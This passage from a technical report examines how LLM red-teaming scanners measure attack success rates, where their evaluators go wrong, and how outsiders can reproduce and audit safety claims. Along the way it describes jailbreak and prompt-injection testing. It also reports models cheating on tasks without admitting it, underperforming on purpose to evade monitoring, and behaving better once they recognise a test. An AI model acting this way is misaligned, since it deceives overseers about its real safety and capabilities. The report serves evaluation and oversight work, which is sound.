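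### PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval

Microsoft's PyRIT is a set of components that testers assemble themselves. Its documentation lists prompts, attacks, converters (which alter prompts, much like garak's buffs), targets and scoring. PyRIT also offers standardised scenarios, which should make results from different teams easier to compare.

According to Song's *Scoring Scorers* (2026), early versions of PyRIT relied on string matching, such as looking for the word "Sorry" to detect a refusal, before the team started using language models as judges. Current versions offer both methods. Microsoft's list of scorers includes one that searches for keywords about weaponising anthrax, which could flag a refusal that repeats those keywords. Readers therefore can't tell from "tested with PyRIT" how the responses were scored. The tool stores conversations and scores in a database, but the Cloud Security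 Alliance notes that it doesn't generate a formal report, so testers also choose what to count.

Giskard, from a company of the same name, adapts its tests to the product. In the 2024 version that Brokman and colleagues examined, the tester describes what the model is for. Most tests also use a list of safety requirements, either ready-made or written by a language model for that attack. Another model writes attack prompts based on the description and requirements, and the evaluator uses the same information to decide what counts as a failure. If a developer rewrites the description between two checkpoints, both the attacks and the criteria for failure can change.

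Meta's CyberSecEval mostly tests the code that models write. One test gives the model the ten lines that precede a known security flaw and checks whether the model reproduces it. Another test describes the same programming task in words. The scanner searches the model's code for insecure patterns using rules written by Meta's security experts.

### The 2024 comparison

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran the late-2024 versions of all four scanners on four models, using about 5,000 prompts. They grouped the attacks into broad categories to compare the scanners. These are the ASRs for jailbreaks, as measured by each scanner's own evaluator and rounded to whole percentages.

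| | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

GPT-4o's rate ranges from 8% to 55% across scanners, which reflects differences between the scanners more than GPT-4o's behavior. Results are hard to compare even when scanners use the same category name. For code generation, garak measured 82% on Mistral Small and CyberSecEval measured 14%, but garak's prompts ask for malware, while CyberSecEval mainly checks for insecure code.

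The researchers also labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the evaluators, and used these labels to calculate a "margin of error" for each ASR. The term usually means uncertainty from a limited sample, but they use it for mistakes by the evaluator. For example, they report a margin of 0.12% for garak's 41 gradient-based prompts (GCG-style attacks) on Command R, where sampling alone would give a margin of about 15 percentage points.

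The largest margin, 26%, was for garak on Command R, with prompts that invite the model to continue biased or offensive text. Brokman and colleagues equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. This is the worst result for any category and model, so it doesn't mean that garak misjudges 37% of attacks in general. Their results table doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms, so readers can't use it to correct the ASRs.

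Some of the small margins look like misprints. PyRIT's multi-turn test used only 20 prompts per model, so one wrong verdict would be 5% of the total, yet two of its four margins are 0.1% and 0.2%. My best guess is that these are proportions with a percent sign added by mistake, which would make them 10% and 20%.

 If all the margins below 1% are misprints of this kind, PyRIT's simple average rises from about 8% to 12%, above Giskard's 11%, and PyRIT would no longer have the most reliable evaluator by that measure. (Weighting by the number of prompts would keep it ahead.)

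The examples of evaluator errors are more instructive than the averages. One of Giskard's string-matching evaluators counted the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. One of garak's detectors missed a response because it only matched the persona's name when a colon followed it. Model-based evaluators failed in other ways. One identified harmful advice in a response but passed it because the response also contained a refusal. Giskard also generated a requirement that the assistant offer a way to report problems, then failed a good refusal for not meeting it.

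These figures are too old to be a basis for choosing a scanner. garak has since gone from version 0.9 to 0.17, which came out in September 2026 according to Rubinlake's *Garak Assess*, and PyRIT reached version 1.0 in July, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*.

garak's developers have also started testing their detectors against responses labelled partly by people and partly by language models. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1, which combines precision with recall (another name for the true positive rate). An F1 above 0.8 earns the rating "excellent".

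An "excellent" F1 rating can mislead someone testing a fairly safe checkpoint. The documentation's example results file shows a detector with an F1 of 0.85, which flags 90% of real hits but also 25% of other responses. On a checkpoint with a true ASR of 2%, this detector would report about 26%. Testers should check the two error rates, which are also in the file, rather than rely on the F1.

### Separating the attacks from the evaluators

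A tester can find out why two scanners' results differ by scoring each scanner's responses with both evaluators. In this invented example, both scanners tested the same checkpoint with the same settings.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack suite A | 18% | 11% |
| Attack suite B | 35% | 24% |

Scanner A reports 18% and scanner B reports 24%, a difference of 6 percentage points. But suite B scores 17 points higher than suite A under evaluator A, and 13 points higher under evaluator B, an average of 15. Evaluator B gives a rate 7 points lower than evaluator A on suite A's responses, and 11 points lower on suite B's, an average of 9. The two averages add up exactly to the headline gap:

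24 − 18 = 15 − 9 = 6

The scanners look fairly similar only because suite B's more successful attacks and evaluator B's lower scores partly cancel out. If evaluator A replaced evaluator B, the gap would grow to 17 points.

The averages also don't show that evaluator B lowers the rate by 4 points more on suite B than on suite A. Suite B may produce more of the hedged or fictional responses on which the evaluators disagree, and reading those responses is the quickest way to check. The table can't show which evaluator is right, so the tester still needs human labels for a sample from each suite.

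garak can do part of this work itself. Besides the default harness, garak's *Managing it* describes one called "pxd", which runs every chosen probe with every chosen detector. The detectors must look for the same kind of failure, though. A search for product keys will find nothing in a set of phishing emails, and its rate of zero would not mean that the emails were harmless.

Rescoring saved conversations is also less exact when the evaluator controls the attack. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, the evaluator's score after each response determines whether the attack continues. Suppose evaluator A wrongly scores the third response as a success, which ends the conversation. Evaluator B later scores the saved conversation as a failure, but if B had been used during the attack, the attack would have continued and might have succeeded at the fifth turn. Rescoring would then understate the success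 rate that a test run with B would have measured. The tester can avoid this by running every conversation to a fixed length, or by repeating the attack with each evaluator in control.

### Single scores and grades

For buyers who want a single number, garak can score a whole scan from 1 to 5, where higher is better. However, garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on this score instead of the full report is a security risk, "without exceptions".

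The calculation starts with two grades for each pair of probe and detector. One grade depends on the pass rate, which is 100% minus the ASR. The other depends on a Z-score, which compares the pass rate with those of a reference set of models:

Z = (pass rate − average of the reference models) / their standard deviation

garak keeps the lower grade, then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two most important tiers of probes. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to bad results, so grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 average 2.5 instead of 4. The first tier counts twice as much as the second, and lower tiers don't count at all.

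In NVIDIA's sample report for a small DeepSeek model, very different pass rates received the same grade. On one test of hidden instructions, the model passed 27.7% of the time, which was slightly better than the reference average. On another, it passed 74.7% of the time, which was slightly worse than average. Both results received a final grade of 2. Pass rates of 51.5% and 77.6% on two other tests earned the same absolute grade of 3, so a checkpoint could improve by 26 percentage points on a test without changing that grade.

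A checkpoint's Z-score can also change just because the reference models change. The sample report used 23 reference models from May 2025. If a checkpoint passes 70% of the time and the reference models average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points, its Z-score is +0.5. If a newer reference set averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same checkpoint's Z-score drops to −1. garak's *Calibration* acknowledges that frequent updates to the reference set make runs hard to compare. A developer who publishes a series of checkpoints should therefore use the same reference set for all of them or omit the Z-scores.

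An average attack success rate depends on how the tester weights the categories. In Brokman and colleagues' results for garak on Command R, the rates were 73% for jailbreaks, 48% for gradient-based attacks, 23% for continuation prompts and 74% for malicious code. The simple average of these rates is 55%. Pooling all the prompts gives a lower figure, 37%, because more than 70% of them were continuation prompts. Publishing the category rates and prompt counts lets readers calculate either average.

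### Making a comparison that others can repeat

The developer should use the same versions of the scanner, the prompts and the evaluator for the whole series. For a model-based evaluator, this includes the exact model, its instructions and the score at which a response counts as a success. A hosted model can change without notice, so an open-weight evaluator is safer for a series that will run for months.

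The configuration file may not contain every setting. NVIDIA's example doesn't set a temperature, but its log shows a request sent at about 0.38. The example also has the scanner skip the model's visible reasoning. The developer should check a few actual requests and responses before relying on the recorded settings.

The next step is to score every saved response with each evaluator. In garak, this requires the main log, because the hit log contains only the responses that a detector flagged.

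Failed requests need their own column because scanners count them in different ways. garak keeps a separate count of responses it can't score and leaves them out of the denominator. Red Hat's tool marks a prompt as rejected if the model returns an HTTP error, as though the model had refused. If an overloaded server returned errors for half of all requests, Red Hat's method would roughly halve the attack success rate (ASR).

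Lan and colleagues found an extreme case of missing results among scanners that check model files. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of 135 labelled cases. It was right about all 67, but its perfect accuracy excludes the other 68.

After upgrading a scanner, the model's developer should retest at least one old checkpoint. Suppose an early checkpoint had an ASR of 12% with the old version and has 17% with the new one, while a later checkpoint has 15% with the new version. Measured with the same version, the ASR fell by two points between checkpoints, but without the retest it would appear to have risen by three. Upgrades will often raise the measured rate in this way, since garak's developers expect scores to worsen as they release new versions.

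If the old checkpoint is no longer available, the developer can rescore its saved responses to measure the effect of a new evaluator, but can't measure the effect of new attack prompts. The developer should then start a new series for those prompts and mark the break in the table.

### Is it enough for scanners to agree on the direction?

Scanners rarely agree on the level of risk, but in simple cases they can still agree on whether a checkpoint is safer than the last one. If two evaluators score the same responses, both should show the same direction of change on average, provided each has the same error rates on both checkpoints and flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. For example, one may report that the share of harmful responses fell from 40% to 30%, and the other that it fell from 20% to 15%.

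Scanners that use different attacks can correctly report opposite changes in ASR between the same two checkpoints. Suppose the ASR for encoded requests rises from 10% to 25%, while the ASR for persona prompts falls from 40% to 20%. A scanner whose prompts are 80% encoded requests and 20% persona prompts will report a rise from 16% to 24%. A scanner with those proportions reversed will report a fall from 34% to 21%. This could easily happen during training, because models get better at decoding. According to garak's package page, an old GPT-3 variant was vulnerable to only two kinds of encoding, while the more recent ChatGPT was much more susceptible.

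Brokman and colleagues' jailbreak results suggest that scanners often disagree. All four scanners agreed on which model was safer in only two of the six pairs that the four models make. Checkpoints from one training run might give a different result, because these were different models and some of the gaps were as small as one or two points. But the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints are often just as small.

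Scanners can disagree by chance alone when the change between checkpoints is small. If the true ASR falls from 10% to 8%, and two perfect scanners each test 400 independent goals on each checkpoint, their results will show changes in opposite directions about 27% of the time. Agreement isn't strong evidence of a real change either, because two scanners will agree on a direction about half the time even if the true rate hasn't changed.

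Two scanners can also agree because they share a mistake. If both count hedged answers as refusals, and the later checkpoint hedges more but reveals just as much harmful information, both will report an improvement. A third scanner with the same flaw would make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

Comparing only the direction of change also treats a fall from 40% to 39% the same as a fall from 40% to 5%, though only the second would matter to most users. A developer who wants to claim an improvement based on several scanners should compare the same category of attack in each, report the size of every change with its interval, and have people label a sample of responses from both checkpoints. If the scanners still disagree, the developer can publish the conflicting results and say which attacks got easier.

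## What outsiders can check, and what they need for it

When an outside tester and a developer report different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same checkpoint, the tester can look for the cause only in what the developer has shared. That may be a table of results, the stored responses, query access to the model, or the weights.

### From a results table to the weights

A reader who has only a results table can check the arithmetic. In a test of 400 goals with one response each, every ASR is a multiple of 0.25%. A published rate of 9.1% therefore means that the developer left out some goals, averaged several responses or made a mistake. Readers can also calculate intervals and check whether the developer's description matches the figures. But they can't tell from the table whether the judge was right, or even whether the developer ran the test.

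With stored transcripts, outsiders can find garbled answers that the judge counted as refusals, check that the prompts match their description, and try another judge. For tests of agents, the transcripts need to include the model's actions as well as its final answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models for cheating, which means exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it, and found that every model it tested tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Even transcripts with this detail can't prove which checkpoint produced them or that the developer kept them all.

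Outsiders can collect their own responses if a fixed version of the model is available through an API, the interface that customers' programs use to send requests to a model. They can repeat the published test or try new attacks, and a much higher rate under the same settings would cast doubt on the developer's figure. However, they can't see the weights, and hidden instructions or filters may affect the responses, so their result describes the service on the days they tested it and the checkpoint only indirectly.

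Outsiders who can download a checkpoint control nearly every part of the test. They can calculate the checkpoint's hash, choose the settings, turn off every external filter, and repeat the test years later. If the developer has released earlier checkpoints too, they can check the whole trend. They can't use the download to check a hosted product built on the same weights, because its operator may have added safeguards that nobody can download.

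Some developers give selected evaluators supervised access to unreleased models, which is the only way outsiders can directly test a closed model's intermediate checkpoints. How much the evaluators learn depends on the terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. At AL1, the lowest of the paper's three access levels, evaluators can only send prompts and get minimal information about the model. At AL3, the highest, they can examine the model's inner workings and get comprehensive information. An evaluator with AL1 access to an unreleased checkpoint can therefore do less with it than a member of the public can do with a checkpoint they have downloaded.

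Evaluators also often have little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. The model or its safeguards may also change after the evaluators have finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI had been unable to run proper tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The institute's results therefore covered a slightly different configuration from the one users got.

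### Rescoring, rerunning and new attacks

An outsider can rescore the developer's stored responses, rerun the same test, or test the same claim with new attacks. Rescoring checks only the judge's verdicts. A rerun sends the same goals to the same checkpoint under the same settings, so it also checks whether the model responds similarly again. Researchers often call a rerun a "reproduction" and a test of the same claim by other means a "replication", though usage varies.

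Suppose a developer reports 36 successes on 400 goals, an ASR of 9%. An outsider reruns the test and finds 52, or 13%. If the two runs count as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.09 × 0.91/400 + 0.13 × 0.87/400) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The 4-point gap therefore has a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 8.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the rerun does not refute the developer's report, but it does little to confirm it because the true gap could be as large as 8 points.

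An outsider could learn more from the same two runs if the developer had published the result for each goal. Suppose 28 goals succeeded in both runs, 8 only in the developer's and 24 only in the outsider's. The totals are still 36 and 52, but the paired interval for the difference runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The outsider could then rescore the developer's responses with their own judge. If that judge counts 50 successes instead of the developer's 36, the difference between judges explains most of the gap. If it also counts 36, the gap more likely comes from a difference in settings, safeguards or the model itself.

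When the developer has published only totals, the outsider can use more goals. With 1,600 goals from the same source and the same 13% rate, the interval would run from 0.7 to 7.3 points. Going beyond 1,600 would help little, because the developer's 400 goals contribute a margin of 2.8 points that no outsider can reduce.

Outsiders can use new attacks to disprove broad claims that rerunning the original test would not disprove. If an outsider invents a jailbreak that works on half the goals, a claim that the model resists jailbreaks would be wrong, even though the developer's 9% figure may still be correct for the attacks in the original test.

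*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test of this kind that the research organisation FAR.AI ran on four released models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each model. It called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

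Finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence that a model is safe than finding hundreds is that it's vulnerable. If FAR.AI's tool assembles 1,000 attacks at random and none is a universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of the attacks it could assemble this way might still be. The search also can't rule out attacks that use undocumented techniques.

Attacks tailored to one model can make other models look safer. Anthropic warns that some of its audits may have this problem, because its researchers often built scenarios around the models they were working with.

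### Choosing a K2-V2 checkpoint

Before rerunning a test, an outsider has to load the right weights. *K2-V2*, LLM360's model card for its 70-billion-weight model, explains how. LLM360 uploaded several checkpoints from each stage of pretraining and midtraining to one repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Each checkpoint's tag gives the stage (base, mid_1, mid_2, mid_3 or mid_4), followed by a checkpoint number or the word "final". For example, base_0720000 is a pretraining checkpoint, and mid_4_final is the last one from the fourth stage of midtraining.

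To load a checkpoint, an outsider puts its tag in the "revision" argument of the loading function. Without that argument, the function loads the repository's default version. The outsider should also record the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository, because the owner could later attach the same tag to different files. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, should come from the same revision. LLM360's example sets the revision only for the model, so someone who copies it and loads the tokenizer separately could mix two versions.

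The tags work well, but the card lists no attack success rates for outsiders to reproduce. LLM360 gives ability scores for the base model and the end of each midtraining stage. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the score rises from 27.8 for the base model to 94.7 after the third stage, then falls to 91.4. Because ability changes this much, an outsider comparing attack success rates across these checkpoints should also test harmless requests.

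LLM360 warns that it did not optimise the base model for safety or refusals, and it directs people who want a chat assistant to a separate model, K2-V2-Instruct. A results table with a column headed only "K2-V2" could therefore refer to any of several very different models. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes up about 140 gigabytes, so an outsider who downloads the wrong one wastes a lot of time and storage.

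### The record to publish with each result

The earlier sections give reasons for recording most of the details an outsider needs. The table lists these details and compares them with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities.

| Item | What to record | STREAM's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | run, stage, step, parents and hash of the weights | exact model version |
| Configuration | system prompt, chat format, sampling settings, reasoning mode, length limit and tools | elicitation techniques |
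| Safeguards | refusal training, filters and monitors active during the test | safety mitigations active during the test |
| Goals | source, version, number and how the tester chose them | number of test items |
| Attack budget | attempts, turns, rewriting rounds, attacking model and access to verdicts | no separate item |
| Judge | model, instructions, threshold, TPR and FPR with counts | grading model, process and whether the developer compared it with other graders |
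| Counts | successes and attempts for each goal | summary statistics, uncertainty and number of runs |
| Exclusions | errors, blocked requests and missing answers | no separate item |
| Software and dates | scanner and library versions, and dates of testing and judging | no separate items |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard with advice from 23 experts in government, research, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for each of the 28 criteria it meets in full and half a point for each it meets in part. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for explaining its judge in a separate paper but not in the system card. Without this rule, readers of checkpoint results would have to search several documents that might describe different versions of the test.

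STREAM also includes useful items that the record above lacks. Developers must explain which threat a test bears on and what scores would be strong evidence that a dangerous ability is present or absent. For full credit, they must state whether they set those score ranges before running the test. They also report how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about what they meant. A developer with a series of checkpoints could likewise publish the rise in ASR it had decided beforehand to tolerate.

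The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming. They designed it to grade only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn full marks for a clear account of a badly designed test, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe.

Official guidance is still incomplete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is for automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

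A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 language models on three ability benchmarks to illustrate generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can separate differences between models from differences between questions. In many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It could help a developer who tests many checkpoints on the same goals, though the three benchmarks didn't involve attacks.

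In July, NAAIMES, an international network of AI evaluators, published its own best practices for automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The document excludes adversarial testing, even automated tests of refusals. A developer who publishes attack success rates can start from any of these guides but will have to add the attack budget, the judge's error rates and the rules for exclusions.

Developers are most likely to consider the hash of the weights unnecessary. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had run their final biological and chemical safety evaluations on the model version they released. It recorded no such statement for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Such a statement is valuable after the confusion over o1's near-final checkpoint, and a published hash would let an auditor confirm it.

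### Withholding hazardous material

Developers can publish most of this record while keeping the successful prompts and the responses to them private. Redacted examples can show readers what the test was like. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a test question about biological weapons has the pathogen and other key details blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, roughly how long a good answer would be, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. For anything more sensitive, they recommend that the developer give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

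*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) proposes stricter rules for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers would have to publish everything needed to rerun their evaluations unless doing so would create a material risk. In that case, they would show the material to reviewers in confidence and publish a summary, the reasons for the redactions, and a statement of what the reviewers examined. If confidential review was also impossible, they could mention the result but not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold or safe to release.

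That last rule might discourage developers from reporting their most sensitive tests. But a claim that nobody outside the company can examine is only the company's assurance, and readers should give it less weight even if no conference requires them to. The proposal also lets reviewers challenge the level of secrecy, so researchers couldn't avoid scrutiny by calling every prompt dangerous.

A third party can check a secret test without publishing any of it. Before testing, the developer sends the third party a hash of the prompt file. Afterwards, the developer hands over the prompts, responses and verdicts. The third party recalculates the hash to confirm that the prompts haven't changed, has people label a random sample of responses, and sends some of the prompts to the checkpoint. The third party should draw the sample, because the developer could leave out the worst responses. Its statement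 should name the checkpoint, the number of responses it examined, anything it couldn't check, and who paid for the work.

Alternatively, the third party can withhold the prompts from the developer. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It starts with models that process images as well as text. It doesn't test attacks, but the same arrangement would suit attack tests because developers couldn't train on prompts they had never received.

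### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of leading models on 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia. iAfrica reported that the tracker covers reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), prompt injection, manipulative design, excessive token use and ideological bias.

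GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%. A rate of 0.8% can't come from one attempt at each of 25 scenarios, so Gray Swan must have averaged several attempts or used partial scores. The 3.3-point gap between Astra and the Claude models is equivalent to about 0.8 of a scenario, so a single scenario in which the Claude models usually cheated and Astra never did could account for it. One scenario could not account for the far larger gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

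In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other content the model processes. Gemini 4 Argon was compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These are best-of-15 rates, or close to it. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 17% would produce Nemotron's 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* repeats Argon's 2.3% as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks, so readers could easily compare it with a single-attack rate from another source.

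Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the developers it ranks, though it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. The company has raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. In October it announced a red-teaming contest with $300,000 in prizes from itself and leading AI labs. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes also co-authored a study of an earlier Gray Swan competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

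OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking, which may make readers suspect favouritism. The prompt injection results are some evidence against that. Nvidia helped develop most of the benchmarks, but one of its models did worst, and Google, which isn't among the three named customers, did best. A less obvious problem is that developers who use Gray Swan's platform may have trained their models to resist similar attacks. Their lower rates would then be accurate for these tests but might not hold for attacks from elsewhere.

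Apollo Research, which also evaluates models for developers, has published some of its rules on conflicts of interest. It refuses payment that depends on the results, doesn't accept miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps employees with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation. Readers of any commercial ranking should check whether its publisher has rules like these and lists which of the ranked companies are its customers.

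The tracker reports results only for released models, not for checkpoints from earlier in training. A developer could use it as outside evidence for the last row of a checkpoint table, but not for the trend in the rows above.

### When a rerun can't settle the question

Suppose a developer reports an attack success rate of 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% for the release version. An outsider reruns the test on the release version and also gets 4%. This supports the claim that the model is fairly resistant to the attacks, but it is no evidence that the rate was ever 12%. Outsiders can't check the claimed improvement unless the developer releases the earlier checkpoint or lets an evaluator test it under supervision.

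Rerunning a published test may not reveal selective reporting, even when every published figure is accurate. For example, a developer might test a checkpoint with a true attack success rate of 12% on five different sets of 400 goals and publish only the lowest result, typically about 10%. An outsider who reruns the published set will probably get a low figure again, because those goals are somewhat harder to achieve. New goals would give about 12% on average, but a two-point difference is well within the margin of error for tests of this size.

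If a company published its testing plan in advance, outsiders could ask about any missing results. An auditor with access to the company's logs could count the runs directly. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers list every safety claim in a paper along with the evidence for it. This would expose untested claims, but it would be less useful for finding tests that the researchers ran and never mentioned.

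A model behind an API may change between the developer's test and the outsider's. If the developer measures a rate of 9% and an outsider measures 20% three months later, the outsider can't tell whether the first figure was wrong or the service has changed. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to declare any uncertainty that comes from changes to the checkpoint or its deployment. Developers can reduce that uncertainty by offering dated versions, publishing each version's withdrawal date, and keeping old versions available to researchers after ordinary customers lose access.

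The outsider can also send a fixed set of harmless prompts at the start and end of testing. A sudden shift in the answers suggests the system has changed, although a new filter for harmful requests might not affect these answers.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI's later system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did.

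If some checkpoints recognise tests more often than others, the attack success rate (ASR) could show a false trend. Suppose a model fulfils 10% of harmful requests when it takes them to be real and 2% when it recognises them as a test. If an early checkpoint recognises 20% of the test prompts, its ASR is 8.4%. If a later one recognises 70%, its ASR is 4.4%. Outsiders who reran the test would also find that the ASR had nearly halved, yet people who send real requests would succeed as often as before.

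Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by using prompts that resemble real conversations. They can check whether it still does by comparing the results with its responses to similar requests in actual use. Usually only the developer or operator has those conversations, and privacy rules may prevent them from sharing the text. A trusted third party could review a sample confidentially, as it would review hazardous prompts, and publish only how often the tested behavior occurred in tests and in actual use.
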